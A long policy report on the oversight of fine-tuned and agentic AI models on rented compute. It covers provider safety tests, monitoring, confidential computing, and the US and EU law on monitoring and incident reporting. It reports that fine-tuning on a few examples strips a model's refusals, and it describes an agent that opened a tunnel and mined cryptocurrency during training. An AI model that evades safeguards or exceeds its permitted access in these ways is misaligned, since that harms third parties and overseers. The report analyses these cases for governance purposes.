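According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests the new model after training in 13 categories, including hate, violence, self-harm, sensitive data and advice on committing illegal acts. Each category has a pass mark, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many of its answers fail. The customer can see which categories caused the problem, correct the training data and try again.

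Microsoft's test simulates a conversation with the tuned model and looks for the same four kinds of harm as its data scan. The service keeps only the verdict on whether the model is deployable. Microsoft says customers can't get around the test by pausing a job, because they get a usable copy of the half-trained model only after a safety evaluation.

Microsoft's description of these checks names only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, which are all old models by now. The first two are still relevant because Microsoft extended training on them for existing customers in February 2026, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) on the company's blog. It is less clear whether newer models go through the same tests.

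Neither company gives its pass marks or the number of test conversations. The number matters because a small test can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model did something harmful in one conversation in 1,000, a test of 500 conversations would miss it about 61% of the time (0.999⁵⁰⁰), and a test of 3,000 would miss it about 5% of the time.

The larger gap concerns agents, because both companies' categories describe harmful content, such as a violent answer or instructions for shoplifting. The ROME agent opened a tunnel and mined cryptocurrency while working on coding tasks, and it could have done so without writing an offensive sentence. To catch such behaviour, a provider would have to give the tuned model tools and a sandbox and watch what it did. Thinking Machines tested its own base model, Inkling, with tools before releasing it, but its terms do not commit it to repeating the tests after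 a customer has changed the model.

Test results can also change when the training data and settings have not. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a model had failed although an earlier model with the same dataset and settings had passed. A reply said OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. Customers should therefore record and date each test result, and should not assume that a failure proves the data is at fault.

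### Monitoring and withdrawal

Suppose the insurer's model passes and goes into use. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, says the company monitors its services with automated systems and human reviewers. Microsoft also analyses prompts and answers for harmful content and signs of misuse, but large customers with a managed account may apply to modify this monitoring. Foundry has separate content filters that block answers above a set severity by default, and Microsoft says the customer can adjust all of them.

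Google's Gemini models come with filters that customers cannot configure, according to Google Cloud. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* also describes Model Armor, an optional paid service that screens prompts and responses for attacks and harmful content. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an optional validation step during training, which measures how well the model is learning rather than whether it is safe. It is unclear whether Google also screens the training examples or tests the tuned model for harm.

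AWS promises less for Amazon Bedrock, its service for using and customising AI models. In April 2026, *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* stated that AWS's automated classifiers "may" cover customers' fine-tuned models. It also warned that customers might have to pay for failed training jobs if automated tests found answers that broke the base model developer's terms. AWS did not say what these tests were or when it ran them. AWS also ruled out human review at that time.

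By October, the version for AWS's European cloud allowed AWS staff to review flagged traffic for two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. AWS would keep all traffic for these models for up to 30 days, with a temporary exemption for some customers. This version does not mention fine-tuned models, so European customers cannot tell from it whether AWS would monitor theirs.

A provider that hosts a customer's model can withdraw it if something goes wrong. Microsoft says Foundry customers who use the serverless option, in which Microsoft runs the hardware, cannot download their tuned model. Cutting off access therefore removes the model from use. Thinking Machines may suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably decides that the customer's use of the service poses a security risk to "any third party". That would cover an agent attacking a stranger, but suspension would not stop an adapter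 already running on the customer's own machines.

Tuned models can also disappear for ordinary commercial reasons. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, including customers' tuned versions, on 14 January 2027. An investigator who wants to test a suspect tuned version needs to do so before then. Tinker customers normally have 30 days to export their files after a contract ends, but not if Thinking Machines ended it because they broke the rules.

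| Service | Screening of training data | Test of the finished model | Monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Happens in practice, according to customers; method not disclosed | Promised, in 13 categories | Promised, by machines and people |
| Microsoft Foundry | Promised for GPT-4o and GPT-4 models | Promised for the same models | On by default; customers can adjust the filters, and some can apply to change abuse monitoring |
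| Amazon Bedrock | Not disclosed in AWS's account of abuse detection | Mentioned in April 2026; method not disclosed | AWS "may" use it; coverage of tuned models unclear |
| Google Cloud | Unclear | Unclear | Fixed filters by default; further screening optional and paid |
| Tinker | Right to review, no obligation | No promise in the terms | Right to monitor, no obligation |

### How customised training weakens safeguards

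Testing the finished model is especially important because training can undo the base model's safeguards, meaning its learned tendency to refuse harmful requests. In an early study, researchers from Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now several generations old. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that ten training examples costing less than $0.20 were enough to compromise the safeguards. The resulting models no longer refused to write malware and hate speech. The paper's title says that fine-tuning can compromise safety "even when users do not intend to", so the insurer would have reason to test its model even if all its data were harmless.

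More recent work suggests the problem persists. Microsoft (2026) described a technique for removing safeguards and showed its effect on Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. It concluded that fine-tuning on small amounts of data can affect safety and that safeguards can be more fragile than developers assume. But it said current methods meaningfully reduce harmful output in many real products.

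Thinking Machines ran a similar experiment before it published Inkling's weights in July 2026. It trained versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on tasks involving hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These versions gave no help beyond what existing open models already provided. The company concluded that refusals do not remain a reliable safeguard once the weights are public, and that the release was safe because the model's dangerous capabilities were limited. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling, but Thinking Machines made the final judgement about its own product. Its summary gave no scores for the altered versions.

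Both 2026 experiments removed safeguards on purpose, so they show that removal is possible but not how often an ordinary company loses safeguards by accident. The earlier study is more relevant to that question, though it tested much older models.

A customer can measure how tuning affects a model's refusals by giving the same harmful requests to the base model and the tuned one. Suppose the base model complies with 10 out of 1,000 requests and the tuned model with 60. A refusal rate of 94% might look acceptable on its own, but the tuned model gives harmful answers six times as often as the base model. The base model's published scores can't replace this test. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports a score of 98.6% on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, but that score is for Inkling before any customer has trained it.

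### How duties pass down to the customer

A company that trains someone else's model usually accepts at least two sets of rules, one from the platform and one from the base model's developer. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* requires customers using Anthropic's models, and those customers' own users, to follow Anthropic's usage policy and its list of supported countries. On Tinker, the licence for another developer's model is a contract only between that developer and the customer, and Thinking Machines accepts no responsibility for the model beyond making it available.

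Tinker customers are also responsible for the training data, everything done through their accounts and their use of the finished model. They promise not to develop a model that breaks the law. The platform may run partly on other companies' hardware, and Thinking Machines disclaims responsibility for those companies' failures as far as the law allows.

Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* extends these duties to anyone who downloads its weights, including modified versions. If the insurer put a tuned Inkling on its website, it would be responsible for its visitors' compliance and would have to tell them about any important risks it knew of. The policy bans cyberweapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, and removing the model's safeguards to do something prohibited. It does not clearly cover a company that weakens the safeguards by accident.

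The policy may also be hard to enforce. Thinking Machines publishes Inkling under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that does not list banned uses. The separate policy says that anyone who downloads the weights accepts its conditions. However, a renter who gets a modified copy from a third party may never see the policy, and a court might have to decide whether it applies.

Customers are only advised to do much of the remaining work. The model card tells developers to evaluate Inkling for their own use and to add content filters, limits on the number of requests, and monitoring. NVIDIA, which also distributes information about Inkling, tells them to check that the model suits their industry and to address "unforeseen product misuse". This advice doesn't mean that anyone upstream will check whether developers followed it. European law has a separate test for when a company that modifies a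 model takes on the provider's legal duties.

### When the renter trains on its own servers

The insurer could avoid all of the managed service's checks by downloading an open model. Companies can train open models on their own data and run them on infrastructure they control (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). There are legitimate reasons to do this, including saving money and keeping confidential data away from the training service.

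The hardware is within reach of many companies. Inkling has 975 billion weights, and the full-precision version runs on 16 H200 chips, or two ordinary servers. A compressed version needs eight. Low-rank adaptation takes somewhat more memory than running the model. Sixteen H200s have less than 3% of the computing power at which the US remote-access rule applies, so that rule would be unlikely to require an identity check.

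On bare metal, nobody screens the training examples or tests the model before the renter uses it, and the model's developer cannot revoke access. The rental contract and the model's licence still bind the renter, but enforcing either depends on someone discovering a breach.

The renter therefore has to run the checks that a managed service would run. It should keep an exact copy of the training data and of each version of the model, and compare the tuned model with the base model before release. If the model will act as an agent, the test should include ordinary tasks in a sandbox with no internet access, because an attempt to open a tunnel would reveal the problem without harming anyone. Someone other than the team that trained the model should decide whether it passes, since that team has a deadline to meet and no outside service can block the release.

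## Privacy, encryption and constitutional limits on monitoring customers

A company that trains an open model on rented servers can use confidential computing to stop the compute provider from reading what its programs hold in memory. The US Constitution also restricts the searches a government can demand of a provider, a federal statute restricts what the provider may hand over, and EU law forbids general duties to monitor. Most of these limits protect the content of a job and leave the provider much freer to use its billing, power and network records.

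### How confidential computing hides a job

On an ordinary server, a model's weights, prompts and answers are unencrypted in memory and on the links between chips. Anyone with enough control of the server can read them, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Confidential computing prevents this through isolated execution, encrypted transfer and attestation.

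Isolated execution starts with a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the main processor encrypts with a temporary key that the hypervisor cannot obtain. The GPU needs a different method because it must work on unencrypted data. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA's H100 does this. The chip reserves most of its memory, for example 90%, as a protected region, and a firewall blocks the host server from reading it. The researchers also tried to read about four million locations in the address space through which a host controls the GPU. The share that returned a nonzero value fell from 7.94% with the protection off to 0.02%, or 1,042 locations, with it on. NVIDIA has not published what all of those locations contain.

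Data then has to travel between the processor and the GPU over a connection that the provider could tap, so the two sides agree on a secret key and encrypt everything they send. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that each message also has a tag that exposes tampering, and that both sides count messages so that nobody can resend an old one.

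Attestation is signed evidence of what a machine is and how its owner has set it up. NVIDIA builds a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture and never exposes it to software. The GPU produces a signed report of its identity, firmware and security settings, and software in the customer's virtual machine checks the report before sending any work. If an administrator had secretly switched off the protection, the check would fail.

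NVIDIA reports that models running under confidential computing answer prompts at up to 98% of their normal speed. A single confidential virtual machine can use up to eight GPUs, enough for many low-rank adaptation jobs. Blackwell chips also encrypt the links between GPUs, unlike the older Hopper chips. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that most work on confidential computing still concerns running models, although training involves equally sensitive data.

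The protection has gaps. Gu, Stephen and colleagues found that some message headers stay readable and can reveal what type of command the processor is sending. A later paper, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), cites many published flaws in the Intel and AMD processors on which the GPU's protection depends. The system also does not defend against someone who opens the chip package and probes the circuits inside.

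### What the provider can still see and stop

In confidential mode, the provider cannot read the training data, the model's weights or the agent's commands. NVIDIA also disables the GPU's performance counters and limits remote management to anonymous information about the card's health. A monitoring program outside the customer's virtual machine would therefore probably lose many of the readings that workload classifiers use, although a current sensor on the power cable would still work.

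Confidential mode does not hide the account holder, the number of chips, the hours of use, the power draw, or the volume and destinations of network traffic. If the ROME agent had run in a confidential virtual machine, Alibaba Cloud's firewall could still have flagged its connections.

The provider can also still stop the job. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the design does not protect against a host that disconnects a customer's network or cuts power to the GPU. A provider can therefore shut down a server that is attacking a hospital, even if the provider cannot read anything on it.

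### When required monitoring becomes a government search

A government that wanted more information might order providers to inspect customers' data. In *Compute Monitoring* (*Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*), Lu (2025) argues that such an order could violate the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bans unreasonable searches.

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so a company can generally search its own systems for its own reasons. Lu's first premise is that a provider can become a government agent if it searches mainly to help the state. US appeals courts use different tests for this, but they commonly ask what the company intended and whether the government compelled the search.

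The closest precedents concern images of child sexual abuse. US law requires online services to report such images when they find them, but does not require them to search for them. In *United States v. Miller*, an appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it chose to scan files for known images. In *United States v. Bebris*, another appeals court accepted Facebook's brief statement that it had an independent business purpose for scanning.

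Lu concludes that a duty to report known misuse, as in the US proposal of 2024, would not make a provider a government agent, but a duty to search customers' training data might. The leading providers do not publicly claim to inspect the content of training jobs, so they would find it hard to argue that searches required by a new law were their own idea.

The main reply is that providers already ban malicious use and have their own reasons to enforce the ban. Lu accepts that a court might find this persuasive. The argument is good when applied to network alarms, which providers ran before any such law, but much weaker when applied to reading datasets they had promised not to open.

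Appeals courts disagree about whether the police need a warrant to open a file that a company's software has flagged but no employee has viewed. Two have held that opening it without one goes beyond the company's search, and two have allowed it. A provider that wants its evidence to hold up in court would be safer giving the police its traffic records through the proper legal process and letting them seek a warrant for the rest.

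### Whether encryption and contract terms affect privacy rights

A Fourth Amendment search also requires a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu's second premise is that customers can have one in encrypted cloud data. She compares encryption to locking a briefcase, and cites a lower court that likened encrypted files to items in an opaque container. She also relies on Supreme Court rulings that strongly protected mobile phones because they hold so much sensitive information. No court has settled the question for encrypted cloud data.

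The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create a reasonable expectation of privacy under the Fourth Amendment. He compared it to writing in code or a foreign language, which the amendment had not historically protected. Critics reply that encryption is different from a foreign language because nobody can learn or guess a well-made key. Confidential computing strengthens their case because it physically keeps the provider out, as a lock would. Comparing a company's training data to the contents of a mobile phone is less convincing, since the data may contain nothing about anyone's private life.

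Usage records get much less protection. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. The Supreme Court applied this to the telephone numbers a person dials, but not to the conversation itself. Lu expects courts to treat chip purchases and usage logs like dialled numbers.

Courts also disagree about whether a customer consents to a search by accepting the provider's terms. One held that a user of Microsoft's OneDrive had consented because the terms let Microsoft access files when it believed in good faith that this was necessary to enforce the terms. Another held that an email customer kept an expectation of privacy even though the provider had reserved a right to look.

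Lu thinks the terms of AWS, Microsoft and Google may be too vague to remove customers' privacy rights, because none of the companies expressly tells customers that it will monitor content for the police. CoreWeave's standard terms give it broad power to read and disclose customers' information, which makes them closer to the terms in the OneDrive case. A CoreWeave customer on those terms would therefore have a weaker privacy claim, although Kerr argues that terms of service should not count as consent at all.

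### Forced reports and forced decryption

Lu's final premises concern the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts usually allow laws that make companies disclose plain, uncontroversial facts if the burden is reasonable. Lu therefore expects a duty to report customers' names, payment details, computing power or training time to survive a challenge.

A duty to report whether a model could help with cyberattacks is different because the provider would have to judge the model's purpose and abilities, often without access to the data. Lu argues that courts might then apply a stricter test. She advises lawmakers that they can ask for objective usage figures but should avoid demanding customers' content or the provider's opinion of it. She admits that the easiest figures to collect may reveal little about danger.

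Lu also argues that the government cannot make a provider write software to break its own encryption. Some US courts have treated computer code as speech, and cloud companies advertise encryption as part of their commitment to privacy. In her view, forcing them to write code that bypasses it would make them express the government's position. The courts never settled this question in the 2016 dispute between Apple and the FBI over a locked iPhone, because the FBI found another way to unlock the phone.

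This is the most doubtful part of her case. Several scholars distinguish code that expresses an idea from code that only makes a machine work. Governments often require companies to build safety features, many of which now involve software, so a broad right to refuse would threaten those laws too. A government could also avoid the issue without requiring any decryption tool, by barring providers from offering confidential computing to customers they have not identified.

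Even if Lu is right on every point, her argument applies only to what the government can compel. Under it, a provider could still monitor its network voluntarily, and a renter could still agree to inspections.

### Disclosing what the provider already knows

A provider that notices misuse may want to warn the victim or the police, but the Stored Communications Act, a US law from 1986, limits what it can tell them. The Act's central rule, as given in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2010), is that a company offering remote computing to the public may not knowingly disclose the contents of customers' communications unless an exception applies. The version of the Act on the website of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center defines remote computing to include computer processing as well as storage, so the Act fits GPU rental better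 than many internet laws do.

The Act protects "communications", and a court would have to decide whether that covers everything an agent creates during training. The protection also depends on the provider having no authority to use the contents for services other than storage or processing, so a contract that gave a managed training service wider rights over customers' data could weaken it.

Exceptions allow a provider to disclose contents with the customer's consent or when needed to protect the provider's rights or property. A provider may also give contents to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. An agent interfering with a hospital's equipment could meet that test, but one mining cryptocurrency would not. The 2026 wording in PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2702* requires the US attorney general to tell Congress each year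 how many accounts the Justice Department received emergency disclosures from.

The rules are looser for records, such as the account holder's name or the time of a connection. The Act lets a provider give them to a private victim, though its contract with the customer may forbid this. The provider can give them to the government only under an exception or in response to a legal demand, such as a court order.

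| Information | Visible to the provider in confidential mode? | Could US law require a report? (Lu's analysis) | Voluntary disclosure under the Stored Communications Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Probably | Allowed to private parties; restricted to the government |
| Chip count, hours, traffic volume | Yes | Probably | Same |
| Opinion on whether the model is dangerous | Mostly guesswork | Open to challenge | Depends on the customer information it reveals |
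| Training data, weights, agent's commands | No | Doubtful if the provider must search or decrypt | Contents banned unless an exception applies |

Datasets and training methods can also be trade secrets. The renter could sue a provider that passed them to a victim without permission, particularly if the victim was a competitor. Traffic records are safer to share because they usually reveal much less about how the renter trains its model.

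If the data concerns people in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation may apply as well. A cloud provider normally processes personal data on its customer's instructions. If it searches the data for its own purposes, it takes on more legal responsibility and needs its own lawful reason. Network security can be such a reason, but it would more easily justify checking traffic logs than reading an insurer's conversations with its customers.

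### How the Digital Services Act fits rented GPUs

The EU's Digital Services Act sets out when companies that carry or store other people's information are exempt from liability for it. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022) reproduces its articles. Under Article 6, a hosting service is not liable for what a customer stores if it does not know of illegal activity or content. Once it knows, it must act quickly to remove the material or block access to keep the exemption. To be exempt from claims for damages, it must also have been unaware of facts that made the illegality apparent.

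Article 8 bans general obligations on providers to monitor the information they transmit or store, or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. An EU country therefore could not require every hosting company to search all its customers' files. The ban does not stop providers from looking for illegal activity voluntarily, and courts can still order them to end a particular infringement.

The Act's introduction, in the text published by the Council of the EU, states that a provider can gain knowledge from its own investigation or from a sufficiently precise notice. Knowing in general that some customers break the law is not enough. Offering encryption does not by itself count as helping customers break the law. The introduction also states that the Act only provides exemptions, so a provider that loses one is liable only if another law makes it liable.

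These rules suit rented storage better than rented computation. Allen & Overy's *Layer two providers of hosting services* lists cloud companies among hosting services, and keeping a customer's stolen files on a rented disk is clearly hosting. But the Act defines hosting as storing information that a customer provides, whereas an agent's attack consists of commands that the model generates during processing and sends to somebody else's computer. The provider might claim a separate exemption for companies that merely transmit information, but that covers only its role in carrying the traffic, so it is unclear whether either exemption would protect it from a claim over the whole attack. It is similarly unclear how far Article 8 applies to rented computation, since it concerns information that providers "transmit or store".

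Managed training services have a weaker claim to the exemption. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* explains that the EU's Court of Justice has long distinguished neutral hosts from those that play an active role. A company that chooses the training algorithm, runs the job and hosts the finished model is harder to describe as neutral than one that rents out a bare-metal server.

### Why a provider may prefer not to look

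Suppose two European compute providers each rent a server to a company whose agent starts scanning a hospital's network. Staff at the first provider read an alert about the scan. The provider now has specific knowledge of it and must act quickly to keep any exemption from liability it has. The second provider stores the same alert, but nobody reads it, so the provider may remain protected until the hospital complains. By then, the agent could have broken in.

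The Digital Services Act only partly solves this problem. Under Article 7, a provider does not lose its liability exemption merely because it investigates voluntarily, in good faith and with care. But the article does not excuse it from acting on what it finds. Under the Act's introduction, automated tools should also be reliable enough to keep errors low. A provider that closed accounts whenever a workload classifier raised an alarm could struggle to meet that standard, because most of the alarms might be false.

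US law makes it harder to rely on mandatory monitoring of customers. If the government orders a provider to search customers' data, the provider may legally become the government's agent, and a defendant could ask a criminal court to exclude the evidence. If the search is voluntary, the evidence is more likely to be admissible, but the provider can choose not to search. A duty to respond to precise complaints would avoid much of this conflict, because the victim would provide the information and nobody would have to search a customer's files.

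Confidential computing can make it more attractive for providers not to know what their customers run, because they can truthfully tell a court that they could not read the job and sell the same fact to customers as privacy. That excuse is much weaker for traffic records, which providers can still read. Blocking a suspicious connection would limit the harm even if the provider could not tell what caused it.

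### Proving selected facts about a job

Attestation could let a renter prove something about its training without showing the provider its data. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, built a working prototype for large language models on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100. For a fine-tuning job, it would work roughly like this:

1. The renter names the base model, dataset and settings, and software inside the confidential virtual machine loads them.
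2. The software calculates a hash of each input, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data.
3. It runs the training and calculates a hash of the finished model.
4. The processor signs a record that links the inputs, the operation and the result, together with the GPU's own attestation report.
5. An outside checker verifies the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved ones.

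Large datasets complicate the second step because they do not fit in protected memory, and training programs read their examples in random order, which would change an ordinary hash. The prototype checks each example as the program loads it and uses a type of hash that gives the same result in any order. Chantasantitam and colleagues report that the system adds less than 11% to the running time of common operations.

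The checker learns that the renter used a particular dataset, but not whether the dataset is safe. Someone the renter trusts, such as an independent auditor, must first read the data and approve its hash. The renter could also prove what score the finished model got on a particular safety test. This would give the provider of a bare-metal or virtual server some of the assurance that a managed training service gets from its own tests.

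Agents trained with tools are harder to cover because they create much of their training data as they act. It might be most useful to attest that every sandbox ran an approved program that blocks outgoing connections and records commands. The program would make an incident less likely and easier to investigate, but attesting that it ran would not prove the agent behaved well.

The prototype does not protect against physical attacks or leaks through timing and similar side channels. Physical attacks are less of a concern when the renter is the one who must prove something, because the renter normally can't enter the provider's data centre. They matter more if the provider helps the renter cheat.

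*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that attestation of AI workloads still needs research before regulators can rely on it. Providers could start by making it voluntary, for example by offering less intrusive checks to renters that attest their network controls. The renter would disclose this information itself, so the provider would not have to search the renter's data or break its encryption.

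## Monitoring and incident-reporting duties under AI and cybersecurity law

Rental contracts rarely require a compute provider to look for misuse, and few laws do either. The clearest legal duty comes from NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, which requires larger cloud and data-centre companies to monitor their networks and send a first report of a serious incident within 24 hours. AI-specific laws mostly bind the developers of very large models, and they usually require a report only after severe harm. An agent that mines cryptocurrency or scans strangers' networks during training probably wouldn't trigger any of these AI-specific laws.

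### When a renter becomes a model's legal provider

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act's "provider" is the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market, which is a different party from the compute provider. This legal provider must document the model and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties, so a renter that tunes someone else's model needs to know whether it has become the legal provider of a new one.

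Under European Commission guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. A company that modifies such a model may become a legal provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Regulators judge this case by case, but generally presume a significant change if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

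A standard approximation gives the compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

The forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token, and the backward pass about four. Suppose a developer trained a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, and a renter then tunes it on 1 billion tokens:

- The original run took 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10^24 operations.
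- The tuning takes 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion, or about 4.2 × 10^20 operations, which is 0.007% of the original.
- A third of the original compute is 2.1 × 10^24 operations. The renter would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach it.

According to the law firm Freshfields, a renter that does not know and cannot estimate how much compute the developer used should apply a default threshold of a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. The lower threshold is about 3.3 × 10^22 operations, which the renter in the example would reach at about 79 billion tokens. A renter with a large job can therefore avoid becoming a legal provider under the default threshold by finding out the original compute.

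Reinforcement learning also uses compute to generate attempts. The Act's introduction counts generating synthetic data as training compute, so generating these attempts probably counts too. If the renter's agent generated 10 billion tokens and trained on all of them, the total would be about 5.6 × 10^21 operations, still less than 0.1% of the original run.

Some customised training is much larger. Cursor's Lee Robinson said in March 2026 that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from its base model, Kimi K2.5. Cursor would then have used about three times the compute used to train Kimi K2.5, or about nine times the threshold.

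The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies modifying a model become legal providers only in exceptional circumstances. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that businesses making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened". Even a company whose modification exceeds the threshold has provider obligations only for that modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Under the guidelines, further training by the original developer, or by someone working on its behalf, never creates a new model.

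The test spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but compute is a poor measure of danger. Training on ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, once weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. The Commission has some room under the case-by-case wording to treat such a job as a significant change, although its FAQ suggests it will rarely do so.

### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, as BCLP's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025) notes. The European Commission counts loss of control over the model as a systemic risk. The 70-billion-weight model in the example falls below the 10^25 threshold.

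Article 55 requires the legal provider of a systemic-risk model to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
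- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets more exact deadlines. A developer that has signed it makes a first report within two days of learning that its model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and within ten days of learning of a death. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights to an outside computer, and 15 days for most other serious harm.

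These duties suit a company like OpenAI, which runs its own models and can read their logs. If someone downloads an open model and trains it on rented servers, the original developer cannot see how it is trained or used and may never hear of an incident.

A separate set of rules covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose job applicants. Whether these rules apply depends more on how a system is used than on how much compute was used to train it. An insurer whose tuned model answers questions about its policies probably does not have a high-risk system. If the insurer used the same model to set individual prices for life insurance, the system probably would be high-risk, and the insurer could become its legal provider however little it had trained the model.

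The legal provider of a high-risk system must monitor it after release. Once the provider establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and a serious incident, it must report the incident to the national market surveillance authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A company that uses someone else's high-risk system must also monitor it and immediately tell the legal provider and the authority about any serious incident.

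The original Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk rules. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company should check the amended dates before relying on the original timetable.

Incidents during training often fall outside the Act. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but it does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. A company could argue that an agent in a sandbox was still in development. That argument is weaker once the agent has reached a stranger's computer, but the Act has no provision on whether an accidental escape counts as real-world testing.

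### NIS2 and the duty to watch a network

NIS2 is a directive, so each EU country must write it into national law. It covers cloud and data-centre companies that have at least 50 staff, or whose annual turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. It also covers managed service providers, which run computer systems for other businesses. A US-owned cloud company comes under the rules of the EU country where it has its main European establishment. If it has no establishment in the EU but offers services there, it must appoint a representative in the EU.

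Companies covered by NIS2 must manage risks to their systems, and a 2024 Commission regulation sets out what cloud and data-centre companies must do. They must use tools to monitor and log activity on their networks and systems so that they can detect possible incidents and respond. The monitoring should be automatic as far as feasible, and the logs should include relevant inbound and outbound traffic.

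This goes further than most rental contracts, because a regulator could ask why a provider had no system for detecting unusual traffic. However, the regulation concerns the provider's own networks and systems. It does not clearly require the provider to search inside a customer's server, and the EU's Digital Services Act bans general duties to monitor what customers store. The provider can most naturally meet the NIS2 duty by monitoring traffic at its firewall and network cards.

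Reporting starts when a company becomes aware of a significant incident. Suppose a cloud company learns at 9 a.m. on 1 March that an intruder has reached its customers' data:

1. By 9 a.m. on 2 March, it sends an early warning to the national authority or to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT). The warning says whether the company suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether other countries could be affected.
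2. By 9 a.m. on 4 March, it sends a fuller notification with a first assessment of severity and impact, and any technical signs of the intrusion it has found.
3. It sends a final report within a month of the second notification, so by 4 April if it used the full 72 hours. The report gives the likely cause and the remedies. If the incident is still going on, the company sends a progress report instead, and the final report follows within a month of its dealing with the incident.

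It must also tell customers without undue delay if the incident is likely to disrupt the services they receive.

Under the 2024 regulation, an incident at a cloud company is significant if, for example, a service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, a suspected malicious act compromises data connected with the service, or the direct financial loss exceeds €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. Mining on GPUs that a customer has already rented would normally meet none of these thresholds, because the customer pays for the wasted hours and the provider's service keeps working.

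The rule about suspected malice is also awkward to apply to agents, because a cloud company may have to report that its customers' data has been read before it knows whether an intruder or an unsupervised agent did it. The company only has to state a suspicion in the early warning, so it can report on time and correct the explanation later.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute, concludes that existing EU cybersecurity and AI rules only partly address autonomous agents, leaving gaps in how companies deploy, monitor and secure them. One gap is that NIS2 requires a compute provider to protect its own service, but the harm an agent causes may fall entirely on others.

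Since 11 September 2026, the EU's newer Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers that sell digital products to send early warnings within 24 hours about severe security incidents and about flaws that attackers are exploiting, according to Business Quarter's *EU cyber reporting rules enter force* (2026). This duty could affect a renter that later sells its agent as software, but it does not generally cover the rental of computing power.

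### The UK's current rules and pending bill

The UK still relies on its Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which require all but small cloud companies to tell the Information Commissioner within 72 hours about incidents that substantially affect their services.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would widen these rules to cover data centres and managed service providers, according to the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill policy statement*. A company would have to send a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, then identify and warn the customers who had probably been affected. It would also have to report significant security incidents that had not yet disrupted any service. The bill was not law at the start of December 2026. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports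 that the House of Lords was to consider it again on 7 December.

The government has started to treat agents as a separate problem. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, the AI minister announced a specialist team for major incidents involving agentic AI and said the government would consider how the bill could better protect essential services against emerging threats. A response team can help victims only in incidents it knows about.

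### State laws for frontier developers

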